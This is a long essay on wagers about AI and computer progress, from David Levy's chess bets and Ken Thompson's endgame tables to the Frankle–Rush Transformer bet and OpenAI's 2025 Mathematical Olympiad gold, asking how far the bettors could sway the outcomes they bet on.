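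The money can't have been much of a reason to try. If a serious project raised the chance of a win by 25 percentage points, Michie's expected return from the main bet would rise by 0.25 × £1,000 = £250, enough to pay a junior programmer on Levy's 1968 salary for just over three months.

Michie also had an easier way to win the side bet. Giving Slate and Atkin a few useful suggestions might have counted as helping to develop their program. The bet had no written terms or agreed judge, so Michie could at least have argued that it did, though the dispute never arose.

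Michie had designed a chess-playing procedure in 1947–48 with Shaun Wylie, a fellow codebreaker at Bletchley Park, and he later returned to chess. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Donald Michie* page lists a 1976 paper on a chess system that takes advice, and a 1978 paper with Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec on representing knowledge of endgames, the phase when few pieces remain. Maarten van Emden, who visited Michie's Edinburgh unit, recalls a low point in 1975, followed by new funding. By 1980 he found several people there working on endgames.

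None of this seems to have produced a program that could play Levy a whole game. Michie wanted a computer to use advice that a chess expert could write down and understand. This was a sensible subject for an AI researcher, but it wasn't the quickest way to beat an international master. He kept working on chess, as he had intended, but apparently dropped, or never reached, the part that could have won him the side bet.

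### Levy's influence on both sides

Levy couldn't stop anyone from improving a program, but he could decide how to play against it and had some control over when a serious test took place. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as writing that he had seen no reason to play a formal match before 1977, because no program was good enough. He then found a sponsor, the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, which paid fees to him and the Northwestern programmers.

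Levy was also helping his opponents. From 1971 he hosted or directed the annual American computer chess tournaments, where programmers talked during and between games and picked up each other's ideas. Levy considers this exchange the main reason the programs improved every year. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) describes a typical scene at the world championship in Toronto, where Levy commentated while the programmers joked and their computers broke down.

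Levy played a part in the tournaments, but Newborn and Ben Mittman of Northwestern did much of the organising. When asked in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006) whether Levy had organised the second tournament, Newborn says only that "maybe David helped Ben". Levy claims he suggested a world championship while in a hotel bar in Atlanta in 1973, but Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy* also cites a Soviet programmer who credits his own team with the idea.

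From late 1977 Levy had a contract to help Texas Instruments write a chess program, while he still had £1,250 bet against chess programs. The program was for a home computer, so it was little threat to him, but the contract shows why the bet is a poor guide to what he wanted. He was building a career in computer chess, and better programs helped that career even if one of them eventually made him lose the bet. The publicity from the bet helped too, and he later called it "very good for my career". His interest in winning conflicted with his interest in the programs' progress, but he seems to have pursued both cheerfully.

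### The 1978 match

By then outsiders expected Levy to win. Creative Computing (1977) described him as likely to collect several thousand dollars in 1978. His match against Chess 4.7 began on 26 August 1978, five days before the bet expired, and continued into September. The program ran on a powerful Control Data computer in Minneapolis.

Levy had worked out a strategy to exploit the program's main weakness, its inability to search more than a few moves ahead. He checked each position for short tactical tricks, then made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear only much later. He overdid it in the first game and nearly lost, but drew. He won the next two. With the match going well, he tried a risky, tactical game in the fourth, and the program beat him. He returned to his quiet strategy in the fifth game and won, settling the six-game match at 3½–1½, according to the Chess Programming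 Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*.

The fourth game is the best evidence of how much Levy's style mattered, though one game can't show it precisely. Levy estimated that the program was at least 200 rating points weaker than he was. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player with a 200-point advantage is expected to score about 76% of the points, or 3.8 out of 5, and Levy scored 3.5. If he had played all five games the way he played the fourth, he might well have lost to the same program. Winning the bet against Levy therefore required a program that could beat him when he was playing specifically against computers, which was harder to build than one that played equally well against ordinary opponents.

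The parties also relied heavily on goodwill to settle the bet. A program had beaten Levy in a game, but everyone took the bet to mean a match, and nobody seems to have argued. In a letter of February 1979, which the Chess Programming Wiki reproduces, Levy reports that McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly, but that Kozdrowicki had not paid despite several calls and letters. If the others paid in full, Levy collected £1,000 of his £1,250.

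McCarthy sent a friendly letter with his cheque, saying he didn't mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, he said, and all the real progress had come from "brute force" programs that examined enormous numbers of positions without much understanding. That doesn't explain why his forecast was wrong, because brute force had brought programs closer to beating Levy than the methods he preferred had. He had been too optimistic even with help from an approach he hadn't counted on.

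### Cray Blitz and Deep Thought

In 1979 the computer scientist Dan McCracken suggested that Levy wouldn't make another such bet. Levy promptly bet him $1,000 that he could hold out against chess programs for five more years. In April 1984, at the end of that period, Levy played the world champion program, Cray Blitz, and won 4–0.

The score overstates Levy's superiority, because Cray Blitz lost two of the four games to hardware failures, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Advances in Computer Chess 4*. Its team also had to relay moves between London and Minnesota by terminal and telephone. But Robert Hyatt, one of its programmers, doubted that they could have won without these problems. Levy had trained hard for the match and refined what he called his "do-nothing" strategy. His training partner was Danny Kopec, who had written the 1978 endgame paper with Michie, so a member of Michie's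 circle did influence the contest between Levy and the machines, but in Levy's favor.

After this victory Levy stopped betting. He saw that programs were making serious progress, though he didn't expect to lose for a while. He offered $1,000 of his own money to the first team to beat him in a match, and persuaded *Omni* magazine to add $4,000. The prize doesn't imply a probability, because nobody had put up money for Levy to win. For at most $1,000, he remained a well-known opponent for programmers to try to beat. His refusal to make a third bet is better evidence of how he rated his chances.

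He also made a forecast whose outcome he could do little to affect. In about 1986 he plotted the ratings that programs had achieved against humans and drew the best-fitting straight line through them. The line reached the world champion's level in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Levy was proud of this, but he admits that shortly before the match he hadn't believed the program could improve enough in time. He had spent years hearing researchers predict progress that came late, and this made him trust his own forecast too little.

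Deep Thought, a program from Carnegie Mellon, won the prize in December 1989 by beating Levy 4–0 in London. Michie arranged the match, and Levy again prepared with Kopec. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* quotes Peter Jansen, who operated the program, as saying that bookmakers' odds had strongly favoured Levy. Levy says he had predicted a 4–0 defeat.

Such a prediction would be suspect if the player stood to gain by losing, because he could lose on purpose. Levy had $1,000 and a 21-year record to protect, and he prepared seriously, so his forecast looks sincere. He had also given up competitive chess in 1978 and knew better than the bookmakers how rusty he was. By his own account, his rustiness didn't affect the result, because Deep Thought was stronger than he had ever been.

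### Rook and pawn against rook

Levy also made smaller bets, which are more useful for working out whether telling people they can't do something can cause them to do it. At the 1974 tournament in San Diego, he told the programmers of CHAOS, one of the competing programs, that they wouldn't be able to make a computer play the ending of rook and pawn against rook perfectly within a year. The computer had to win with the extra pawn whenever a win was possible and, playing the other side, draw whenever a draw was possible. They bet him $100. A year later they paid him, admitting that the task was so difficult that they hadn't been able to start.

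In Toronto in 1977, Levy, "being rather greedy", as he put it, made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, of the team behind the Soviet program Kaissa. Levy staked a case of Scotch against Arlazarov's case of vodka, and this time they had a proper arbiter, the endgame expert Yuri Averbakh. About a year later Levy heard that he had lost.

The dates suggest that the bet did not prompt the work by Arlazarov's team. The Chess Programming Wiki page lists a Russian paper on the computer analysis of a rook ending, dated August 1977, the month of the Toronto championship. Aaron Futer, who later published the winning analysis with Arlazarov, co-wrote that paper, and Arlazarov co-wrote another on the subject that year. Arlazarov could influence the outcome, but he probably accepted the bet because he had inside information that his colleagues had already done much of the work.

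The best example of a challenge that prompted someone to work on the problem involved no bet. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, was also in San Diego in 1974. He remembers Levy declaring in the bar that a computer would never play rook and pawn against rook. Thompson went to his room, did some calculations, and came back the next day to say that it could be done. Levy dismissed the idea. Thompson, who says that angry isn't quite the right word for how he felt, went home and worked on endgames, "probably for about ten years".

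His method was to work backwards. The computer first marks every position in which the stronger side has already won or has reached a simpler ending known to be winning. It then marks each position from which the stronger side can move to a marked one, and each position in which every move by the weaker side leads to a marked one. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and those left unmarked are not wins. To play the ending, a program only has to look up the answer, however many moves away the win is.

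Levy objected that the wins took too many moves. That would have been a good objection to an ordinary program searching forwards, but the real difficulty was the number of positions. The pawn can be confined to 24 squares, because the left and right halves of the board mirror each other, and each of the four other pieces can be on any of 64. That gives up to 24 × 64⁴, or about 400 million, positions for each side to move. This was a lot for a computer in 1974, but Thompson could work out the number in an evening.

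Thompson finished his tables for endings with up to five pieces in the mid-1980s, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Thompson's Databases*. An earlier table covered queen against rook. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes top players who called that win easy and then repeatedly failed to achieve it against the computer's defence.

Comparing Thompson with the CHAOS team suggests that a challenge is more likely to work when the person challenged already knows how to meet it. Thompson had a method he could carry out himself, so his effort could raise the chance of success from almost nothing to nearly one. The CHAOS programmers had no idea how to begin, so extra effort might have changed very little. Thompson was also annoyed and evidently liked the work, which made ten years of it easier for him than for almost anyone else. The $100 didn't matter much, since the people who stood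 to lose it did nothing and Thompson had no money at stake.

Thompson was recalling events from about thirty years earlier, and he was already competing in computer chess, so he might have turned to endgames anyway. Arlazarov's colleagues solved the rook ending without any prompting from Levy. Levy's challenge probably had a large effect on how Thompson spent his time and a smaller one on when computers mastered endgames.

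The wording also mattered. Levy won $100 from the CHAOS team because they had only a year, and Thompson would have lost that bet too. But the claim Thompson heard in the bar had no deadline, so he could take ten years and still prove Levy wrong.

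## Three wagers between researchers about the methods they worked on

In March 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik made two bets about methods that they and their close colleagues had developed, whereas Levy's opponents had bet mostly on chess programs that other people were writing. Jackel ran a machine learning department at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory in New Jersey, and Vapnik was a theorist in the department. Each bet was for a fancy dinner. Yann LeCun, who built the department's best-known neural networks, signed as witness.

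### Two dinners at Bell Labs

A neural network passes its input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, to reduce errors on a set of examples. Nobody could explain why LeCun's networks were so good at reading digits they hadn't seen before. Jackel bet that by March 2000 people would understand this, with clear conditions and mathematical bounds. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, with a clause that he would still win if he found the explanation himself.

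Vapnik was the obvious person to find it, because he had helped to create the theory of how well a trained system does on new examples. Leaving out a small term for the level of confidence, a standard bound from that theory is

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √(h(ln(2n/h) + 1)/n),

where n is the number of training examples and h is the method's capacity, the largest number of examples it could fit however someone labelled them. With a capacity of 60,000 and 60,000 training examples, the square root is about 1.3. The theory then guarantees only that the network will get no more than 130% of new digits wrong. In practice the department's best networks misread about one in a hundred.

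Jackel lost this bet. Researchers were still arguing about the explanation long after 2000.

The clause about Vapnik removed an awkward incentive, since without it he would have owed a dinner for proving an important theorem, although the recognition would have been worth far more to him than the dinner. The clause also made the bet harder for Jackel to win. With a dinner at stake on each side, Jackel needed at least a 50% chance that someone other than Vapnik would find the explanation to break even on average. If he thought that any explanation found had a 25% chance of being Vapnik's, he needed about a 67% chance that anyone would find one.

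Vapnik proposed the other bet, wagering that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. He had a rival method, the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates its invention to 1991, when a colleague in Jackel's group implemented an algorithm of Vapnik's. She remembers the group as "very stimulating and competitive", but its members also worked together. In the year of the bets, Jackel, Vapnik, LeCun and Guyon all helped write *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), which compared methods of reading digits.

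Vapnik's own method greatly improved his chance of winning this bet. LeCun told Mitchell on the podcast series *Machine Learning* that support vector machines and probabilistic methods pushed neural networks aside until they became "the topic of mockery". He blames this partly on researchers' preference for methods with a tidier theory. If he is right, the failure that lost Jackel the other bet, and a dinner, also improved Vapnik's chance of winning this one.

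A corporate decision that neither Jackel nor Vapnik could have planned had at least as much effect inside Bell Labs. AT&T split up in 1996, which separated LeCun's researchers from the engineers who turned their networks into products. The patents on LeCun's convolutional networks went to NCR, a maker of bank machines, where by his account nobody knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun became a department head and moved his group to image compression.

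Vapnik still lost, because he needed practically everyone to stop using neural networks. If 100 groups used them in 1995, and each had an independent 95% chance of stopping by 2005, the chance that all of them stopped would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Banks were already using LeCun's networks, which at one point read more than 10% of US checks, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. LeCun, who witnessed the bet, returned to neural networks in 2002 and was working on them at New York University when the bet expired. His work alone could therefore have made Vapnik lose, provided Vapnik accepted that LeCun met the bet's condition of being in his right mind.

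Vapnik's taste in methods doesn't seem to have changed after he lost the dinner. By 2015 deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, dominated machine learning. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports that he acknowledged its practical success but said it had the flavour of brute force. McCarthy had made the same complaint about chess programs. Vapnik's bet had combined a judgement about which methods were intellectually satisfying with a forecast of what other people would use, and the dinner depended only on the forecast.

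### A gelato for learning without labels

Neural networks returned to computer vision in 2012, when one won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. The next year, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used one for a harder task, object detection, in which a program must name each object and draw a box around it. The standard test was PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs containing 20 kinds of object, such as cats, bicycles and sofas.

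Their system, R-CNN, used both Vapnik's method, support vector machines, and a neural network, the method he had expected to vanish. It first picked out about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object. The neural network turned each region into a list of numbers describing its appearance. Support vector machines, one for each kind of object, then used those numbers to decide what the region showed.

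Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, reported a score of 53.3% on the 2012 edition of the test. This was more than 30% better than the previous record, so that record must have been about 41% or lower. The score rises when a program finds objects and falls when it gives false alarms.

PASCAL VOC had only thousands of training photographs, too few to train such a large network well. The Berkeley researchers first trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, and then adjusted its weights using PASCAL VOC. Training a network on one task to prepare it for another is called pre-training, and the later adjustment is called fine-tuning.

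Alexei Efros, also a professor at Berkeley, didn't expect this to work so well, because the two collections had such different categories. In his talk *The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!*, he recalls wondering whether the ImageNet labels had helped or the network had just needed to see more pictures. On 23 September 2014 he made a bet with Jitendra Malik, who co-wrote the R-CNN paper. Malik would buy him a gelato, with one scoop of chocolate and one of vanilla, if by the same date in 2015 a method could match R-CNN on PASCAL VOC detection without extra human labels for pre-training.

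The terms that Efros quotes include nothing that he would owe if he lost. Taken literally, they let him win a gelato without risking anything, so the bet would be worth accepting at any probability of winning above zero and gives no lower bound on his confidence. It does show that he took the possibility seriously enough to put his name to it, and that Malik was willing to bet on the value of the labels in his own system.

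Efros was betting on self-supervised learning, in which a program creates a training task whose answers are already in the data. Efros, Carl Doersch and Abhinav Gupta cut two neighbouring squares from a photograph and trained a network to predict one square's position relative to the other. Nobody has to label anything, because the program that cuts the squares already has their positions. To predict well, the network must learn something about objects, for instance that a cat's ears are usually above its eyes.

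This exercise helped with detection, but not enough. On the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, the method scored roughly 46%, against 54% for a comparable R-CNN pre-trained on ImageNet's labels. Efros lost the bet when the deadline passed. In December 2015, a computer vision conference in Chile featured what he calls the first four self-supervised papers, including his own. Malik co-wrote another of the four, on learning from the way a scene changes as the camera moves, so he was helping to develop methods that might have lost him the bet if they had worked sooner.

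### Did the gelato change anyone's research?

Efros gave the talk that opens with "It all started with a bet" almost ten years after the bet, and in it he lists relevant work going back to the early 1990s. Virginia de Sa published a paper on learning classification from unlabelled data in 1994, and Efros himself worked in 2011 on a method that learned to recognise an individual object by contrasting it with many others. The question he put to Malik followed naturally from R-CNN's success, and anyone in the field could have asked it.

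The timing also suggests that the interest came before the bet. All four papers were public by about May 2015, eight months after the bet was made. Eight months is long enough to do the experiments, but four groups are unlikely to have started at once because of two scoops of gelato. If the gelato cost $5, raising his chance of winning by even 50 percentage points would have been worth $2.50 to Efros.

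The bet probably did more for publicity. It gave a technical question a funny story, a benchmark and a date. LeCun liked Efros's talk at the conference and posted about it on Facebook, and Gupta still uses the wager in *Self-Supervision* to introduce students to the subject. The publicity may have brought some people into the field, but nobody has good evidence of how many, or of whether they would have come anyway.

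Pre-training with labels continued to work better for several more years. In November 2019 Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook released Momentum Contrast, or MoCo, one of the first methods to beat labelled pre-training on PASCAL VOC. MoCo makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it differently, and trains a network to give them similar descriptions and to give other photographs different ones. A second, slowly changing copy of the network produces descriptions of thousands of other photographs for comparison.

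He's team tested different kinds of pre-training with the same detector. On the usual PASCAL VOC measure, it scored 60.2% with no pre-training, 81.3% after pre-training on ImageNet with labels, and 81.5% after MoCo pre-training on the same photographs without labels. On a stricter measure, which requires more accurately placed boxes, MoCo led by 55.9% to 53.5%. With another version of the detector, MoCo was slightly behind on the usual measure, so the two methods were roughly level on that measure.

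Efros had allowed one year for something that took a little over five. Those figures also show a flaw in the bet's wording. The detector with no pre-training scored 60.2%, above R-CNN's 53.3%, although the editions of the test differed and the newer detector had more training data. Under the literal terms, a better detector could eventually have won Efros the bet without showing anything about the value of labels. The comparison he cared about required using the same detector on both sides.

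Efros also points out in his talk that the choice of alterations is a form of supervision. If a person decides that an image should keep the same description after a change of colour, the network learns that colour doesn't matter much. The original bet prohibited only extra human annotations, so MoCo would have qualified. For a stricter version, the bettors would have had to decide how much human advice to allow.

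### Will a Transformer still lead in 2027?

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on whether "a Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Transformers already dominated language processing when they made the bet. Frankle bet that they will, and Rush bet that they won't. The proposition is reproduced in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on the wager.

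Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Its attention layers compare each token with every token before it and draw more information from those that match best. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", this can help the network connect "it" with the trophy.

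These comparisons take more computation as the text gets longer. Each attention operation needs about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 2 million for a text of 2,000. The model must also store information about every earlier token. Dubach estimates in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that a model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 320 gigabytes of memory for this when reading a million tokens.

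A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size instead. For each new token x, the model replaces its summary h with Ah + Bx, where A and B are tables of numbers learned in training. Doubling the text therefore only doubles the computation. The drawback is that the model has to discard information before it is clear what will be needed later. If someone asks for a telephone number from page three, a Transformer can still access it, but a state-space model may have discarded it.

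Hybrid models combine attention layers with state-space layers. Jamba, which AI21 released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven state-space layers. The attention layers let the model look up exact details, while the state-space layers reduce the computation it needs.

Rush had S4 in mind when he made the bet. He told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that he had been interested in this state-space model, which was doing well on various tasks. He had also been preparing a talk on how Transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that the core design had hardly changed. He wondered whether the same would be true five years later.

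In the same interview, when the bet had about 1,500 days left, Rush said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He reasoned that companies have to plan very large models years ahead and so avoid risky changes. He also expected chip designers to build hardware to suit Transformers, making it even harder for alternatives to catch up. He described his side as a bet on his optimism about scientific exploration, and said he wanted to support someone who found something radically new on a small budget.

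At least by October 2022, Rush expected to lose the wager, so it would be wrong to infer from it that he thought a Transformer would probably be defeated. He was supporting a kind of research he valued. The reasons he gave for expecting to lose are better evidence of what he believed than the side he took.

### What the bettors could do about it

Rush was a professor at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, most of them Transformers. After the bet, he and his collaborators trained language models without attention. In 2024 they converted existing Transformers into hybrids that kept only some of the attention layers. He later joined Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and worked on its Composer model.

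Frankle was at Harvard and was chief scientist of MosaicML, a start-up that helped other companies train models. Databricks, a data software company, bought MosaicML in 2023, and he became chief AI scientist there. His team released DBRX, a large Transformer, in 2024. His work probably did little to help him win, because the Transformer was already ahead and many richer companies were improving it.

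Each had more power over how the bet was resolved, because they had left "Transformer-like" vague. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate an output by gradually removing noise, Rush replied that one of them, Imagen, was still mostly T5, a Transformer, with a diffusion model on top. He wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built mainly from Transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to talk to Frankle. Potts pointed out that Rush could lose by being too generous about what counted.

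A trader on Manifold noticed the same problem with hybrids when asking about Jamba. It qualifies as Transformer-like if any use of attention is enough, but not if most of its layers must be attention layers. An even looser reading might make it nearly impossible for Frankle to lose by including pure state-space models, since researchers have shown that many of them can be written mathematically as a simplified attention layer.

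The definition could change the odds a lot. Suppose a model made entirely of attention-based blocks has a 74% chance of leading at the deadline, a hybrid with only a few attention layers has 25%, and a model with no attention has 1%. Frankle then has a 99% chance of winning if hybrids count and a 74% chance if they don't. No experiment either man could run in the last few months would change the odds that much.

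Forecasters have given quite different odds. Two undated copies of the Manifold market show Frankle's chance at 56% and later at 64%. One trader stopped betting on Rush after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better training instead, which was close to Rush's own worry. Metaculus, a forecasting website, opened a similar question in May 2024, and another undated copy shows it at 98%, with only 19 forecasters. The figures may come from different times, and the two groups may have read the definition differently.

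As of early December 2026, with less than a month left, Frankle is very likely to win. No model without attention is known to lead most language benchmarks, but hybrids have become a serious alternative. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses standard attention in only a quarter of its layers. The companies with the strongest models publish little about their designs, so an outsider can't rule out that a leading model is a hybrid. Even if one is, Frankle should still win unless the two men decide not to count hybrids in his favor.

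### Researchers who won't bet

These wagers are well known partly because few others like them exist. In 2018 Bollacker, Paritosh and Welty started a column in *AI Magazine* to collect bets on the future of AI. In the opening column, *The AI Bookie*, they asked for predictions that someone could judge clearly when the time came. They discouraged bets "too specific to an institution or individual", which are also the bets that a participant can most easily influence.

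Their colleagues loved the idea but sent them almost nothing. Three years later, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker reported in *Betting on bets* that they had published three full bets, all obtained through "direct, in-person arm twisting". One of the column's editors was a bettor in the first. The magazine's editor recruited people for the second at a symposium. For the third, the columnists used an hour of a workshop to split the participants into groups and have them argue opposite sides. One group stayed interested for almost a year, long enough to finish.

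That group's bet was similar to the one Efros had made. It was about whether machine learning would stop depending on human labelling, a dependence that AAAI, the magazine's publisher, calls "a sort of dirty little secret of AI". The column had also printed ten predictions by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and invited people to bet against them, and nobody did. Readers may have agreed with Horvitz, but they rarely bet on anything else either, so the lack of bets is very weak evidence of agreement.

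Welty and colleagues suggest several reasons for researchers' reluctance to bet. One side will be publicly wrong, and researchers aren't used to a 50% chance of that. The precise terms of each bet took several months to write, and universities give more credit for ordinary papers. Researchers also find it hard to find a claim they truly disagree on. Loyalty can be another obstacle, as it was for someone at OpenAI in 2025.

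Suppose that, because researchers fear embarrassment, being publicly wrong hurts them three times as much as being publicly right helps. A researcher will then accept an even bet only if she thinks she has more than a 75% chance of winning, and her opponent needs the same confidence in the opposite result. Only one of them can win, so such bettors will be right half the time on average. They are therefore overconfident by at least 25 percentage points on average, even if the field as a whole is well calibrated.

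Rush shows that people also accept bets for other reasons. A bettor may want attention for a neglected idea, enjoy an argument with a friend, or care little about losing. A secure career also makes betting easier. Jackel ran a department, Vapnik was already an eminent theorist, and none of the other four was a student whose first job depended on the result. A doctoral student with the same beliefs might sensibly have kept quiet. A survey of everyone at a conference would be a better guide to the field's opinion than any number of bets between volunteers.

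Welty and colleagues found that working out the exact terms of a bet often changed the disagreement and sometimes the bettors' positions. A published bet may therefore no longer reflect what either person thought at the start.

The column's editors proposed settling bets by counting how many papers at major AI conferences support each side, which also gives researchers a little influence over the result. A bettor who writes 5 of 200 relevant papers can move the count by up to 2.5 percentage points without changing anyone else's mind. That could decide a close bet.

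### How far one academic can move a field

In all four propositions, someone bet that the field would change by a certain date. Jackel expected a theory, Vapnik expected neural networks to disappear, Efros expected labels to become unnecessary, and Rush hoped for a new design. The first three lost and Rush probably will too, even though all four worked on the subject and had good reason to want to bring about the change. Four bets are a small and unrepresentative sample.

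Ken Thompson could solve a chess endgame largely by himself, because he had a method and needed only time and a computer, but a field-wide result depends on other people adopting an idea. Suppose that for Rush to win, a new architecture must succeed in small experiments, keep working at large scale, be adopted by a leading company, and then top most benchmarks. If the chances of these steps, each given the ones before, are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the overall chance is 3.6%. A brilliant result from his group might raise the first chance to 0.7, but that would raise the overall chance to only 4.2%.

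Small groups sometimes change a whole field. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent about ten years reviving neural networks with a modest research programme based in Canada. Hinton and two students then built the network that won the 2012 contest. LeCun told Mitchell that in 2012 a leading vision conference rejected papers that used neural networks, and that by 2014 it accepted only papers that used them.

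Even they would have found it hard to forecast how or when neural networks would come back. LeCun says they had all been obsessed with learning from unlabelled data, because they thought deep networks needed it as preparation. The network that won in 2012 did without it. Their persistence had a large effect on whether neural networks came back but much less on when, and most bets depend on the year.

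An executive at a leading company can influence whether a method is adopted. In the example of the new architecture, she could raise the chance of adoption from 0.3 to 0.9 by deciding to use it in her next large model. The overall chance would rise from 3.6% to 10.8%, a gain twelve times as large as the one from the academic's brilliant result. But someone would still need to have invented an architecture worth adopting.

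## A bet declined at OpenAI before the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In about May 2025, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, offered to bet a colleague that one of the company's models would reach a gold-medal score at that July's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. The colleague thought there was "really no chance". He said he would gladly take two-to-one odds against the model, but that it would be "bad vibes" to bet against the team, so they made no bet. Brown tells the story in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast interview from 30 July 2025, after the model had reached a gold-medal score.

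Brown understood the odds to mean a chance of gold below one third. On that reading, the colleague would pay Brown 2 if the model got gold and collect 1 if it didn't, so the colleague would break even if the chance of gold were one in three.

One third is only an upper limit on the colleague's estimate, and "really no chance" suggests a much lower figure. Someone who put the chance at 5% could have offered Brown 19 to 1 and broken even on average. But people who name odds usually want good terms, and the colleague had reason to be careful because Brown was helping with the project and might have seen results the colleague hadn't.

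His refusal is very weak evidence of what he believed. Suppose he stood to win $100 or lose $200. If he put the chance of gold at 5%, his expected gain was 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $200 = $85, and it could not exceed $100 whatever chance he assigned. If he would have given up $100 to avoid being known as someone who bet against his colleagues, he would have refused whatever he thought of their chances. His words are better evidence, though he risked no money by stating odds. He may also have been less certain than he sounded and glad to have a polite reason to decline.

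Brown's offer suggests he was fairly confident, but he didn't say what odds he would have needed. If he would have accepted his colleague's terms, he thought the model had at least a one-in-three chance of succeeding. He also told the story after the model had succeeded, and might not have told it if the model had failed.

### What three researchers could change

The core team was Brown, Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the work was "mostly Alex". Wei had been developing a technique for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for good answers. Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the answer, as it can when the answer is a single number. Wei's technique helped with tasks that are harder to check, such as proofs, which run to several pages and take an expert to grade.

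The ideas came together about six months before the interview, and the final sprint took about two months. Many colleagues were sceptical but thought Wei should be free to try, and early results won some of them over. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Hsu recalls that the team increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours. She began to think a gold medal might be possible when Wei graded the model's answers to an internal test.

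The junior researcher in the earlier example could raise the chance of a milestone from 30% to 31%. Wei could probably make a much larger difference. As a guess, suppose OpenAI had a 10% chance of gold without his technique and a 50% chance with it. A gain anywhere near 40 percentage points is extraordinary for someone who didn't run the company. He could make such a difference partly because most of his colleagues doubted the idea, so few others were likely to pursue it. If a researcher leaves a popular project, someone else will do the work.

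Wei's influence depended on other people's work. He needed a great deal of computing power and a capable model to start from, and he credits the teams that built both the model and the systems for running it. A manager could have lowered the chance from 50% back to 10% by refusing him the computers, just as Wei could have by giving up. Each could have changed the chance by the same 40 points, so their shares of the credit need not add up to 100%.

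Even with this much influence, Wei's two-month sprint would have added only $400 to his expected winnings from a bet with a $1,000 payout, so the money would hardly have mattered.

### Five problems out of six

The model worked under the contestants' time limits, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. It solved five of the six problems and gave no answer to the sixth. Each problem is worth seven points, so it scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. According to Scientific American, 26 of the 630 contestants did better.

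OpenAI wasn't an official entrant, so it hired three former IMO medallists, who each graded every proof and agreed on the marks. A bet between Brown and his colleague would therefore have depended on graders their employer chose and paid. Brown says the proofs are beyond him, so he couldn't have settled the bet himself. But OpenAI published the proofs, which let outsiders look for mistakes. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) examines the solutions and accepts all five.

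The same article gives reasons to think Wei's technique made less difference than the story suggests. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the hardest 2025 problem 50. The other five were rated 25 or less, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. Google had announced in May that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, solved the 2025 problem rated 25 when given four attempts. On this evidence, OpenAI's default chance of gold may have been well above 10%, and the experimental models' main advance was in reliability.

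With the threshold at 35, losing one point on any of the five easier problems would have kept the model from gold. If it had a 95% chance of full marks on each, independently, its chance of full marks on all five was 0.95^5, or about 77%. At 90% each, it was 59%. Wei's recollection that the team had "a strong shot" but no certainty seems about right. An easy set of problems also didn't make gold correspondingly easy, because only about 8% of contestants receive it and the threshold rises when everyone does well.

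### Gold at Google too

Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI. The contest's own coordinators had graded its proofs, so Luong and Lockhart (2025) could use the word "officially" in their title, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Epoch AI notes that Harmonic, a start-up whose model writes proofs that a computer can check, solved the same five problems.

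Brown had offered to bet that OpenAI's model would get gold. If he had bet that any company's model would, Wei's work would have mattered less, as in the earlier example of four laboratories. If Google had been the only other contender, with an independent 50% chance, raising OpenAI's chance from 10% to 50% would have increased the chance of at least one gold only from 55% to 75%. Wei may have decided whether OpenAI succeeded, but an AI would have reached gold in 2025 without him, because Google got gold two days later.

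### Wei's forecasts

In Wei's first week at OpenAI, Brown asked him when a model would win IMO gold. Wei thought 2025 was "really unlikely". He had also been too cautious in 2021, when his doctoral adviser had him forecast how AI would score by July 2025 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. He predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By July 2025, MATH had long been too easy to be a useful test of models, and Wei's own model had just won gold at the IMO, a far harder contest.

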